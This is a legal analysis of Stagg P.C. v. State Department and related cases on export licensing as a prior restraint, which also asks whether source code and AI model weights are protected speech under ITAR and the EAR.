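# Stagg P.C. v. State Department and whether export licensing of AI models is a prior restraint

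## Export licences for information, and what counts as a prior restraint

*Stagg P.C. v. State Department* was a federal lawsuit over whether the US government may require a licence before someone publishes technical information about weapons. A law firm specialising in export control filed it in 2015, and the courts ended the case in 2020 without answering the question. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules against two of Anthropic's models.

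The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and information about them, while the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Stagg* was an ITAR case, but the action against Anthropic came under the EAR, so an argument about one set of rules does not automatically apply to the other.

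### How ITAR reaches information

ITAR is authorised by section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, a 1976 statute that lets the President control exports of "defense articles and defense services" and decide what belongs in those categories. The President has delegated this power to the Secretary of State, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the system. The controlled items appear on the US Munitions List, which had 21 categories, from firearms to spacecraft, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described the scheme in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020). Anyone who exports even one listed item must register with the Directorate and get a licence.

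Each category also includes the "technical data" connected with its hardware, which is how a rule about arms sales covers speech. Technical data means information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item, including blueprints, photographs and written instructions. Software directly related to a listed item also counts, and in August 2026 the State Department (2026) reaffirmed that certain intelligence-analytics software remains on the list. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, basic marketing descriptions, and information in the public domain.

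Releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or the holder of certain other protected immigration statuses. The licence requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* extends to oral and visual disclosure, by telephone or in person. An engineer who explains a missile guidance system at a lecture in New York with one foreign student present has therefore exported the data, unless an exclusion or exemption applies.

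ITAR also treats that release as an export to every country where the student has ever held citizenship. Christopher Stagg, the lawyer behind the suit, later reported a plan to count only current citizenship and permanent residency. *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) lists ten planned rules, none of which would change the definition of public domain.

That definition is the most important text in the case. "Public domain" means published information that is generally available to the public, and ITAR lists eight routes by which it can become so:

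- sale at newsstands and bookstores
- subscriptions open to anyone
- second-class mail
- public libraries
- patents
- unlimited distribution at a conference or exhibition in the United States that the public can attend
- public release in any form after approval by the responsible government agency
- fundamental research at American universities

The list has no entry for posting something on a website, and only the route for public release in any form mentions government approval. A reader could infer that the other routes need no approval, since a separate entry for approved releases would otherwise be largely redundant. On the opposite reading, the exclusion covers only information that entered the public domain lawfully, so whoever first releases technical data still needs permission. State Department notices of 2013 and 2015 leaned towards this stricter view and prompted the suit.

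Someone unsure whether an item is on the munitions list can ask the Directorate for a ruling, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. The Directorate must give a preliminary response within ten working days, and if there is no final response after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster treatment. In the meantime, the Directorate advises people not to transmit the item without registration and approval, according to the Southern District of New York's 2016 trial court decision in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*.

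The State Department may refuse a licence on nine grounds. Most are specific, such as a criminal charge, a missing document or a bad result from an end-use check, but the first is broad. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Policies and Processes*, the Department may refuse whenever it considers that refusal furthers world peace, national security or foreign policy, "or is otherwise advisable". The Directorate must give its reasons, but only as specifically as security and foreign policy permit. An applicant has 30 days to ask for reconsideration by the same Directorate.

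Courts offer little help with an ordinary licence refusal. Section 128.1, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Procedures*, excludes licensing decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute normally used to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The exclusion mentions only that Act, not constitutional claims, which is why Stagg could bring its case.

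Wilfully exporting without a required licence carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The maximum civil penalty was $1,183,736 in 2020. The trial court wrote that even an unintentional violation could lead to civil penalties. The Second Circuit noted that the civil penalty provision does not mention the exporter's state of mind, and declined to decide whether a violation must be intentional.

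The *Stagg* opinions cite section numbers that are now out of date. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a rule that took effect that September, reorganised and renumbered part 120, which contains the definitions. The table lists the old numbers beside those in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* and the related parts as they stood in mid-to-late 2026.

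| Provision | Number in *Stagg* | Number in 2026 | What the old number now holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical data | § 120.10 | § 120.33 | Introduction to the munitions list |
| Public domain | § 120.11 | § 120.34 | Steps for classifying an item |
| Export and deemed export | § 120.17 | § 120.50 | End-use monitoring |
| Grounds for refusal | § 126.7 | § 120.18 | Exemption for trade with Australia and the UK |
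| Licence for unclassified technical data | § 125.2 | § 125.2 | Same provision |
| Exclusion from Administrative Procedure Act review | § 128.1 | § 128.1, repeated in § 120.20 | Same provision |

The words that matter for the constitutional argument, "or is otherwise advisable" and the eight routes into the public domain, remained after the move. The State Department has proposed a further revision of the munitions list and "related definitions", with comments due by 30 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form* (2026). That revision may remove these words.

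### The EAR and published material

The EAR apply to items on the Commerce Control List, to other items within the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, and to some activities of US persons, such as those that could help another country build weapons of mass destruction. Like ITAR, they control information and deemed exports.

The EAR also have their own exclusion for published material, in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that both sets of regulations share the idea that export controls should not cover public information, but they differ in how information can become public. Sending public information to an embargoed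 country may still require a licence, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

The gap between the two is partly the result of unfinished work. In June 2015, both departments proposed new definitions on the same day. Commerce completed its revision, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the EAR, acknowledged in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* that the final rules dealt with only some of the terms that needed to match. The State Department never adopted its proposed definition of public domain.

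Commerce's exclusion is better for publishers, but it is a regulation, which Commerce can narrow and has already narrowed for some encryption software and ready-to-print gun files. An open-weight AI model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, would depend on that exclusion or on the First Amendment to avoid licensing.

The law treats source code, object code and model weights differently. Source code is a program in the form people write and read, in a language such as Python. Object code is that program translated into binary instructions that a processor runs. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which together with its architecture (the design of the network) make up the working model. Under the EAR, releasing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but releasing object code is not. ITAR's definition of software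 includes algorithms, application programs and operating systems, but does not mention weights.

### Two kinds of prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before publication, including a rule that the speaker must first get a licence. The term originally referred to the licensing schemes used to censor newspaper publishers in England (Jakubowski, 2016, *Firearm "Gag Order" Bound to Miss its Mark*). When speech is punished after publication, as in a libel case, a jury can read the words and hear what harm they did. Under a prior restraint, an official can suppress the words based on a guess about the harm they would do, and the public may never see them.

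American courts use different tests depending on whether the government is trying to stop a particular publication or is running a permit system.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county prosecutor had used the law against a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Court left room for prior restraints in exceptional cases, such as preventing the publication of troop transports' sailing dates in wartime.

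In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Pentagon Papers case, the Court held by six votes to three that any system of prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one. The majority did not agree on what would meet that burden. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Brennan required proof that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea.

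The government would find it very hard to satisfy either version for most technical data, because the harm depends on an unknown reader building something later. But Justice White also stressed that Congress had not authorised the injunction. Congress has passed a statute for arms exports, so the government is in a better position than it was in 1971, at least on that point.

Permit systems raise a different problem, because the official has not yet picked out anything to ban. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) involved a cinema operator who showed a film without submitting it to the state censors, although the state conceded that they would have passed it. The Court required three safeguards:

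- The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected speech.
- Within a short, specified period the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
- The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a licensing law may not give an official unbridled discretion over expression. An Ohio city had let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property, and on whatever further terms the mayor "deemed necessary and reasonable". The Court let the newspaper bring a facial challenge, a claim that a rule is invalid as written, without first applying for a permit. Such a challenge is available only against a law whose nexus (connection) to expression is close enough to create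 a serious risk of censorship. The law may regulate speech itself or conduct that usually goes with it. The Court reasoned that speakers censor themselves to please the licensor, and that without written standards a court cannot tell a fair refusal from a hostile one.

If *Freedman* and *Lakewood* govern, ITAR as written seems unlikely to pass when someone simply wants to publish. The phrase "otherwise advisable" is at least as loose as the wording on the mayor's power in *Lakewood*. The Directorate is supposed to decide licence applications within 60 days, apart from national security exceptions, but it never has to go to court to justify a refusal, and ITAR provides no prompt judicial review.

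The main dispute is whether *Freedman*'s safeguards apply to export licensing. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for a public park did not need those safeguards, although it still needed adequate standards for the official to apply. A rule is content-neutral when it applies regardless of what the speaker says. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated ITAR as content-neutral in *United States v. Mak* (2012), a prosecution over submarine propulsion data bound for China. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which Jakubowski describes as requiring that a rule serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than necessary. It upheld ITAR partly because the regulations exclude the most protected speech.

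*Mak* is good authority for punishing a covert transfer to a foreign government, but much weaker for licensing a book or a conference talk, because nobody in that case was trying to publish anything. If the exclusions helped ITAR survive in court, narrowing the public domain exclusion would weaken the government's defence. Jakubowski made a version of this argument about civilian firearms, reasoning that requiring a licence to discuss ordinary guns online would remove the narrow military focus of ITAR that courts had approved.

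### The Justice Department's doubts and the 1984 repeal

Until the end of 1984, a footnote in ITAR explicitly put the burden of obtaining government approval on the person or company seeking to publish technical data, including data developed without a government contract.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that ITAR, as applied to cryptography, was an unconstitutional prior restraint on ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed themselves. A House of Representatives report raised the same objection in 1980.

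The State Department then drafted a narrower rule, which the Office reviewed in 1981. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* distinguished speakers by their connection to a foreign buyer or user. The government could require a licence from an exporter who had arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology. It could also require one from someone who spread technical data to promote a sale, since commercial speech gets less protection from the prior restraint doctrine. But the requirement was "presumptively unconstitutional" when applied to a person with no foreign connection who merely had reason to believe that foreign nationals might take the data abroad and use it to make arms.

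The Office was unsure whether a court would strike down the whole scheme or read it narrowly to save it, and it advised the State Department to do the narrowing itself. These opinions do not bind judges, but they are awkward for the government, which advised against the broad reading of its own regulations despite having every incentive to defend them.

On 6 December 1984 the State Department published a final rule that removed the footnote, effective 1 January 1985, citing concerns about licensing and the First Amendment. Publishers no longer had an express duty to seek approval, but exporting technical data still generally required a licence, and exporting included disclosure to foreign persons in the United States. Publishers therefore still had to work out whether publishing to an audience that included foreigners was itself an export. The Southern District of New York found no further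 revision on the point until June 2015, when the State Department proposed an explicit approval requirement and said the requirement was not new.

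## What the courts decided in Stagg, 2016 to 2020

Two State Department notices led to the suit. People had asked the Department to confirm that public information stays public when combined. On 24 May 2013, the Department replied that someone who combines public data for use on a military item will usually either draw on proprietary information or create a new collection that is not itself public.

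On 3 June 2015 the State Department proposed that technical data should not count as public if someone had released it without authorisation. Passing such data on would break the rules only if the speaker knew it had been released that way. The proposal had no legal force, and the Department, which received about 12,787 comments, never adopted it. The problem was the preamble, where the Department wrote that the requirements "are not new" and that anyone who wanted to publish technical data or discuss it at a conference had to get authorisation. On that view, a person could need a licence to reprint a page from a library book if the original publisher never got one.

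Stagg sued on 28 October 2015. The firm wanted to give a talk at a New York City Bar Association event on 9 February 2016 and to post teaching materials on its website. Both would explain how to comply with ITAR's rules on technical data, and would criticise the government. The firm planned to use examples from bookstores and libraries, and to "aggregate and modify" them. The examples would have been technical data if they had not already been public, and the government had never authorised their release.

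The firm would not say what the examples were, although both the judge and the government asked. A State Department official suspected that ITAR did not cover them, so disclosure might have ended the dispute. Showing the slides to the Directorate would have looked much like the advance clearance that the firm objected to. But the firm also refused to show them to a judge, which would not have raised that problem, and this refusal weighed heavily in the first two rulings.

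### The injunction the courts refused in 2016

Stagg asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would protect it while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Judge Shira Scheindlin of the Southern District of New York refused to grant Stagg a preliminary injunction on 26 January 2016. She held that the firm had standing, because courts ask less of plaintiffs who challenge prior restraints, but called the dispute "little more than a hypothetical problem in search of a solution". Stagg met the requirement of irreparable harm, since even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms qualifies. She assumed for the sake of the motion that the firm was likely to win, and remarked that the government "would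 be wise to note" its arguments. But she found that national security outweighed these points, relying on a 2015 case in which the Second Circuit let a surveillance programme continue although the challengers were certain to win on some of their claims.

The breadth of Stagg's request counted against it. The proposed order would have stopped the government from requiring anyone to get approval before putting privately generated unclassified information into the public domain, even information never published before. Judge Scheindlin wrote that this might release plans for 3D-printed guns that metal detectors miss, defence contractors' missile data, and data on chemical and biological agents. In footnote 47 she added that an order limited to the firm's own use of published data would fail too. Since she did not know what the slides contained, she had to "assume the worst case scenario", such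 as data on highly sensitive defence systems that an unauthorised source had published and the firm had repackaged.

That footnote is hard to reconcile with the prior restraint cases, which require the government to justify silencing a speaker. A worst-case assumption relieves the government of that burden. But a judge cannot assess the danger of a text that the plaintiff withholds, and Judge Scheindlin expressly left open the possibility of a permanent injunction once the court had a full factual record.

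Stagg appealed, and the Second Circuit ruled against it on 16 December 2016 in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Dep't of State* (2016), a summary order, which is a short ruling without precedential effect. The judges agreed that the firm had standing because the government's lawyer had confirmed at the hearing that Stagg correctly described how the government read the rules. They upheld the refusal based only on the balance of hardships and the public interest, without deciding whether Stagg was likely to win.

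Stagg had argued that the Pentagon Papers case ruled this out. The judges replied that in 1971 nobody could say publication would surely cause direct and irreparable damage, but a court could conclude that about material Stagg refused to show it. They also noted that Congress had authorised the arms export rules.

The reply about hidden material is only partly convincing. The State Department's sworn evidence concerned data about weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems that other people might publish under so broad an order. This evidence showed why the order was too broad, but had little bearing on slides made from library books. The judges seem to have recognized the difference. They left the firm free to ask for a narrower order, and did not treat Judge Scheindlin's doubts about it as a ruling, because nobody had asked her for a narrower order.

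The judges also recorded their concern about the government's argument that ITAR covers the republication of information already in the public domain. The government's lawyer could not point to a provision to that effect. Judge Reena Raggi suggested that the government promise not to prosecute anyone for repeating public material. The lawyer would not do so for material released without authorisation, explaining that republication could carry something from an obscure journal onto the internet. After the ruling, the Department posted guidance that nobody needs approval to republish material from printed books, newspapers, journals and magazines found in physical bookstores or public libraries.

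### The same answer in Defense Distributed

The Second Circuit had a recent example to follow when it declined to rule on the merits. Three months earlier, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had done the same in a case about gun files.

Defense Distributed is a nonprofit organisation that creates computer files for making guns. From 2012 it offered some for free download, including those for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down because ITAR might cover them. It complied and asked for a ruling on whether the files needed a licence. The Department took nearly two years to answer, and then refused to exempt most of them.

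*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016) upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction, with two of the three judges in the majority. The majority compared the harm from wrongly refusing the injunction with the harm from wrongly granting it. A wrong refusal would deprive Defense Distributed of its rights temporarily, while a wrong grant would let new gun files spread to foreign websites permanently. The Liberator files were already on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, but the organisation intended to post many more. The majority took "no position" on whether the files are protected speech, whether posting them counts as exporting them, or whether ITAR is an unlawful prior restraint. It added that national defence might outweigh the organisation's claim even if the rules did violate the First Amendment.

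The court knew what kind of files were at issue here, so its decision did not depend on a plaintiff's secrecy, as *Stagg* partly did. But comparing mistakes in this way counts against almost any publication. The *New York Times* could not have recalled the Pentagon Papers once readers had them, and the Supreme Court still let it print them.

Judge Jones, dissenting from Davis's opinion, would have reached the merits and found for Defense Distributed. To export ordinarily means to send goods to another country for trade, so she doubted that Congress had authorised the Department to control free publication within the United States. She also considered the rules content-based, because they covered these files for being about firearms but did not cover designs for jewellery or kitchen supplies. Content-based rules must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction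 is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Judge Jones thought that ITAR failed this test, since it would also restrict hobby gunsmiths and journalists whose posts a foreigner might read.

The government argued that the files were functional because they let someone make gun parts "at the push of a button". Judge Jones answered that a user still needs other software, a printer, materials and know-how, so the files differ from blueprints only in degree. She also found that the licensing system's loose standards, slow decisions and lack of judicial review failed the *Lakewood* and *Freedman* tests. She saw no immediate danger in a world already "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no technical skill was not yet widespread.

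After the full Second Circuit declined to rehear *Stagg* in February 2017, the firm petitioned the Supreme Court. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Rosenberg and Cushing (2017) argued for the firm that the Second and Fifth Circuits had departed from ten other appeals courts, which consider whether a speech plaintiff is likely to win before they weigh anything else. They reasoned that the public has no interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law, so a court cannot determine the public interest without considering the constitutional question. Four judges on the Fifth Circuit had made the same point when their court refused to rehear *Defense Distributed*, and accused the panel of treating the words "national security" as "a magic spell".

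The petition also showed how much the government's position had changed. In 1996, while defending ITAR in *Bernstein*, an earlier suit over encryption software, government lawyers had rejected the idea that nobody could publish without approval, calling it "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation" of the public domain definition.

Rosenberg and Cushing overstated their position when they wrote that neither lower court disagreed that the scheme was facially unconstitutional. Judge Scheindlin had only assumed that Stagg would succeed, and the Second Circuit had not considered the point. Rosenberg and Cushing also did not ask the Supreme Court to decide it, since both of their questions concerned the test for injunctions. Defense Distributed, supported by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did ask in its petition whether ITAR is a content-based prior restraint. The Supreme Court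 took neither case. It denied Stagg's petition on 8 January 2018, and a denial is not a ruling on the merits.

### Judge Failla's reading of the rules in 2019

*Stagg* went back to the trial court, now before Judge Katherine Polk Failla. Both sides asked her to decide the case without a trial, so she had to settle what ITAR required. On 30 January 2019 she ruled for the government, but she read the rules in a way that gave Stagg most of what it wanted.

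She found nothing in ITAR's definition of the public domain that required prior government approval or removed information from the public domain merely because someone had combined or modified it. Courts defer to an agency's reading of its own rules only when the rules are ambiguous, and she held that these were not. The Department's new guidance had not ended the dispute, because it covered only printed sources and did not mention combining them.

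The judge agreed in part with each side about the internet. She treated the eight routes into the public domain as a closed list that does not include the internet as a whole. But she said a library can exist online, and gave the Digital Public Library of America as an example. She also held that uploading controlled data to the public internet is a deemed export.

Stagg asked for reconsideration, but Failla (2019), in *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State et al*, refused in April and wrote that the firm "never truly faced a prior restraint". Her January opinion had included general remarks, based on *Mak*, that ITAR's licensing rules were content-neutral and constitutional. She now limited her First Amendment analysis to the public domain exclusion and to posting public domain material online. She held that Stagg could not challenge the rules for speech that does need a licence because it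 had not shown that it planned any such speech.

In her April opinion, Failla wrote that the Fifth Circuit had found ITAR content-based and subject to strict scrutiny, but the passage she cited comes from Judge Jones's dissent.

### The 2020 dismissal

On 28 December 2020, the Second Circuit agreed with Judge Failla about what the rules covered, but it vacated (cancelled) her judgment and dismissed the suit as moot (983 F.3d 589). Stagg had a personal stake in 2015 because the Department's notices created a credible threat of prosecution. Once the courts ruled that ITAR did not cover the planned speech, both the threat and the stake ended. The Second Circuit also vacated anything in Judge Failla's opinions that amounted to a ruling on the constitutional merits.

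The court drew several distinctions that matter to anyone who works with public technical information.

| What the speaker does | Licence needed under ITAR? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Republishes information available in bookstores or libraries | No, even if nobody authorised its first release | The definition depends only on publication and availability through a listed route |
| Combines such information for teaching | No | Each piece remains public |
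| Combines it to apply it to a military item, with the expertise to do so | Undecided | Stagg did not claim to have such a plan |
| Changes its form, for example the typeface or the length of an extract | No | The technical content stays the same |
| Changes its technical content | Yes | The new version was not in the public domain |
| Republishes material found only on the internet | Undecided | Stagg's complaint did not mention internet sources |

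The distinction between form and content may be hard to apply. Christopher Stagg had declared that the firm wanted to modify information "with application to defense articles" to show new ways technical data can take form. The court read this as a change of presentation, and found the statements too vague to show a threat of prosecution on any other basis. But what he described is close to the special case in which the government still claims that combining public data can create new technical data.

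The court did not resolve the question of internet sources because the complaint referred only to bookstores and libraries. Christopher Stagg mentioned internet sources in declarations at summary judgment, but the court would not let the declarations enlarge the complaint. Others may find Judge Failla's view that a library can exist online persuasive, but the judgment does not rest on it.

Stagg also argued that its facial challenge should survive even if ITAR did not cover its own speech, because *Freedman* and *Lakewood* let people challenge a licensing law without applying for a licence. The court answered that both challengers were subject to the laws they challenged, because Freedman had been convicted and the newspaper in *Lakewood* wanted to use city property. Under those cases, a speaker need not apply for a licence before challenging the law, but must be someone who would need one.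 Otherwise, the court reasoned, any number of people could challenge a licensing scheme that did them no harm.

This outcome is somewhat unfair. The government claimed power over public information and declined a judge's invitation to give up that claim. More than five years after Stagg sued, it avoided a constitutional ruling because the courts found that the rules had never given it that power. An agency that wanted to discourage speech could announce a broad reading of its rules, defend it for years, and lose only because the wording didn't support that reading.

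The court replied that a plaintiff must have a stake in the case at every stage, and that Stagg had gained lasting protection because the government may not reopen the question of whether Stagg needs a licence for the speech described in its complaint. This protection is stronger than an agency's promise to stop, which the agency could take back. As for the lost years, Failla had already explained that Stagg challenged only the text of the rules, and that a claim about past threats would probably have needed facts and evidence that Stagg never supplied. The complaint asked for declarations, an injunction and legal fees, but not damages.

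The reply is sound on jurisdiction, but it does nothing to discourage delay. The firm caused some of the delay itself by keeping its slides secret and later abandoning its claim for an injunction, even though the 2016 panel had left open the possibility of a narrower one.

### What *Stagg* is authority for

The 2020 opinion binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and courts elsewhere may follow it. It held that information available through one of ITAR's listed routes is in the public domain whether or not anyone authorised its first release. That holding rests on the regulation's wording, so the State Department could undo it by adopting a definition like the one it proposed in 2015. *Stagg* is also authority that an agency's public statements can create enough of a threat for a speaker to sue, and that a speaker whom a licensing rule does not cover cannot challenge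 the rule as written.

*Stagg* supports neither side on whether ITAR's licensing system violates the First Amendment. Another court still cited Judge Failla's January 2019 opinion for the Southern District, *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Dep't of State*, in *United States v. Smith*, when it rejected an argument that the provisions before it restricted too much protected speech. The cited pages contain the general remarks that she narrowed three months later and that the Second Circuit vacated to the extent they decided the merits.

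The case offers little help to someone who holds unpublished technical data. Once the data are in a public library, others may repeat them without a licence. The Second Circuit did not decide whether the first publisher needs a licence to put them there, or whether the Constitution would permit that requirement.

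## Whether computer code and model weights are speech

A prior restraint claim requires that the restricted material be speech. Stagg never had to argue this, because slides and teaching materials are plainly speech, but someone who publishes a program or model weights has to establish it first. The government can answer that it is controlling a tool that happens to consist of text or numbers. American appeals judges have disagreed about that answer since 1999, and a petition over gun files has now put the disagreement before the Supreme Court.

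### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised a method of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. ITAR then controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data in a way nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and his program, Snuffle, showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system.

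Bernstein described Snuffle in a paper with equations, in two short programs in C, and in English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, it answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. A federal trial court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that ITAR's licensing of it was a prior restraint. President Clinton then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein also challenged Commerce's regulations, the EAR, and won again in 1997. The appeal therefore concerned an earlier version of the EAR, the regulations Commerce used against Anthropic's models in 2026.

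That version treated encryption more strictly than other software. Posting its source code online counted as an export if a foreigner could access it. The same code needed a licence if it was exported on a floppy disk, but not in a printed book.

On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority opinion in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999) applied the *Lakewood* test for facial challenges. Officials plainly had unbridled discretion, since the only standard was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. The harder question was whether the rules had a close enough nexus to expression.

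Judge Fletcher answered the question of whether source code is speech by looking at how cryptographers use it. Bernstein had filed sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers, who explained that code lets them state a method precisely and lets colleagues compile and test it. She compared this to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs. The government did not seriously dispute the evidence, but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly, without conveying information to the user.

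Fletcher replied in the opinion that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that people write source code partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

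The licensing scheme did not meet the requirements of *Freedman*. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An internal appeal only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the Pentagon Papers exception was not at issue.

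The panel stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and added that much of it "surely is not". In footnote 15, the majority expressed no view on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about object code's expressive uses. The panel nonetheless upheld the trial court's order, which covered object code as well. The majority assumed that Commerce would have kept separate controls on object code, but declined to rewrite the regulations line by line to save them.

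Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that Bernstein himself used code to express ideas. But he wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something, and that few can understand a line of it. He considered exporting code to be conduct not commonly associated with expression, so Bernstein could not bring a facial challenge, but could still have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him. Judge Bright joined the majority because programmers communicate through source code. He also found merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

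On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced that a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit would rehear the appeal, and withdrew the May opinion. Courts can still adopt the withdrawn opinion's reasoning, but none has to follow it, even within the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many of the largest American AI developers.

The rehearing did not take place either, because the government changed the rules. New interim regulations of 14 January 2000 let the Commerce Department exempt "publicly available" encryption source code from licensing, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Within weeks the Ninth Circuit asked both sides whether it should send the case back, according to EFF's *Letter Brief*. The court sent it back on 11 April 2000. Bernstein amended his complaint and argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in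 2003 for lack of standing, according to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that by then a Justice Department lawyer had told the court that the government would not enforce several parts of the regulations.

*Stagg* also ended with the plaintiff no longer subject to the challenged rule. But Stagg got a binding interpretation of the regulations, whereas Bernstein had a lawyer's assurance and a looser rule that Commerce could tighten again.

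### Junger and the cases that treat code as speech

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, decided *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 and has not withdrawn the opinion. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The government allowed him to export his printed textbook without a licence but required one for the software. The trial court ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code carries out encryption rather than describing it.

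The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because people can use it to share knowledge and ideas about programming. It reasoned that programmers communicate through code just as musicians communicate through scores, which most people cannot read. Courts consider what the code can do at a later step, when they decide whether the government has justified its restriction under intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules could stand, so *Junger* is authority that source code is speech but does not settle whether licensing it is an unlawful prior restraint.

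A year later the Second Circuit, the court that would decide *Stagg*, extended protection further and also marked a limit. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* concerned a man who had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, in both source code and object code. The court distinguished code by its audience:

- A programmer who communicates with a computer is never engaged in protected speech.
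- A programmer who communicates with an ordinary user may or may not be, depending on whether the program informs the user or simply acts.
- A programmer who communicates with another programmer is presumptively engaged in speech, whether in source code or object code.

The court recognised the DVD program's code as speech but ruled against Corley. It upheld the ban on the program under intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did.

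### The Third Circuit's ruling of February 2026

Defense Distributed, the gun-file publisher from the 2016 Fifth Circuit case, has also been litigating against New Jersey since 2018. A state law makes it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Because the law involves no export licence and no official decides case by case what the company may publish, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* bears on whether code is speech, but not on whether export licensing is valid.

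The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company on 12 February 2026. In the opinion, reprinted in the appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Judge Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court may not assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". The person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens communicates ideas. A court must consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

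Krause rejected *Junger* because it compared code to a musical score. A score has no purely functional use, she wrote, whereas code can make something happen without expressing anything. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbery is not speech, even though robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. If all code were protected because it could convey an idea, laws against spreading ransomware would need a constitutional defence. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they convey information.

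The chart comparison is weaker than the rest. In those cases, courts considered whether someone hurt by a faulty chart could sue the publisher as if it had sold a faulty compass. A rule on compensation after a crash does little to settle whether the state may forbid publication. The objection to *Junger* is stronger. The Sixth Circuit looked at what code could express and paid little attention to how Junger's readers used it, whereas the *Bernstein* panel relied on evidence about cryptographers. *Bernstein* is usually cited for the slogan that "code is speech", but in this respect it is closer to the Third Circuit's approach than to the Sixth's.

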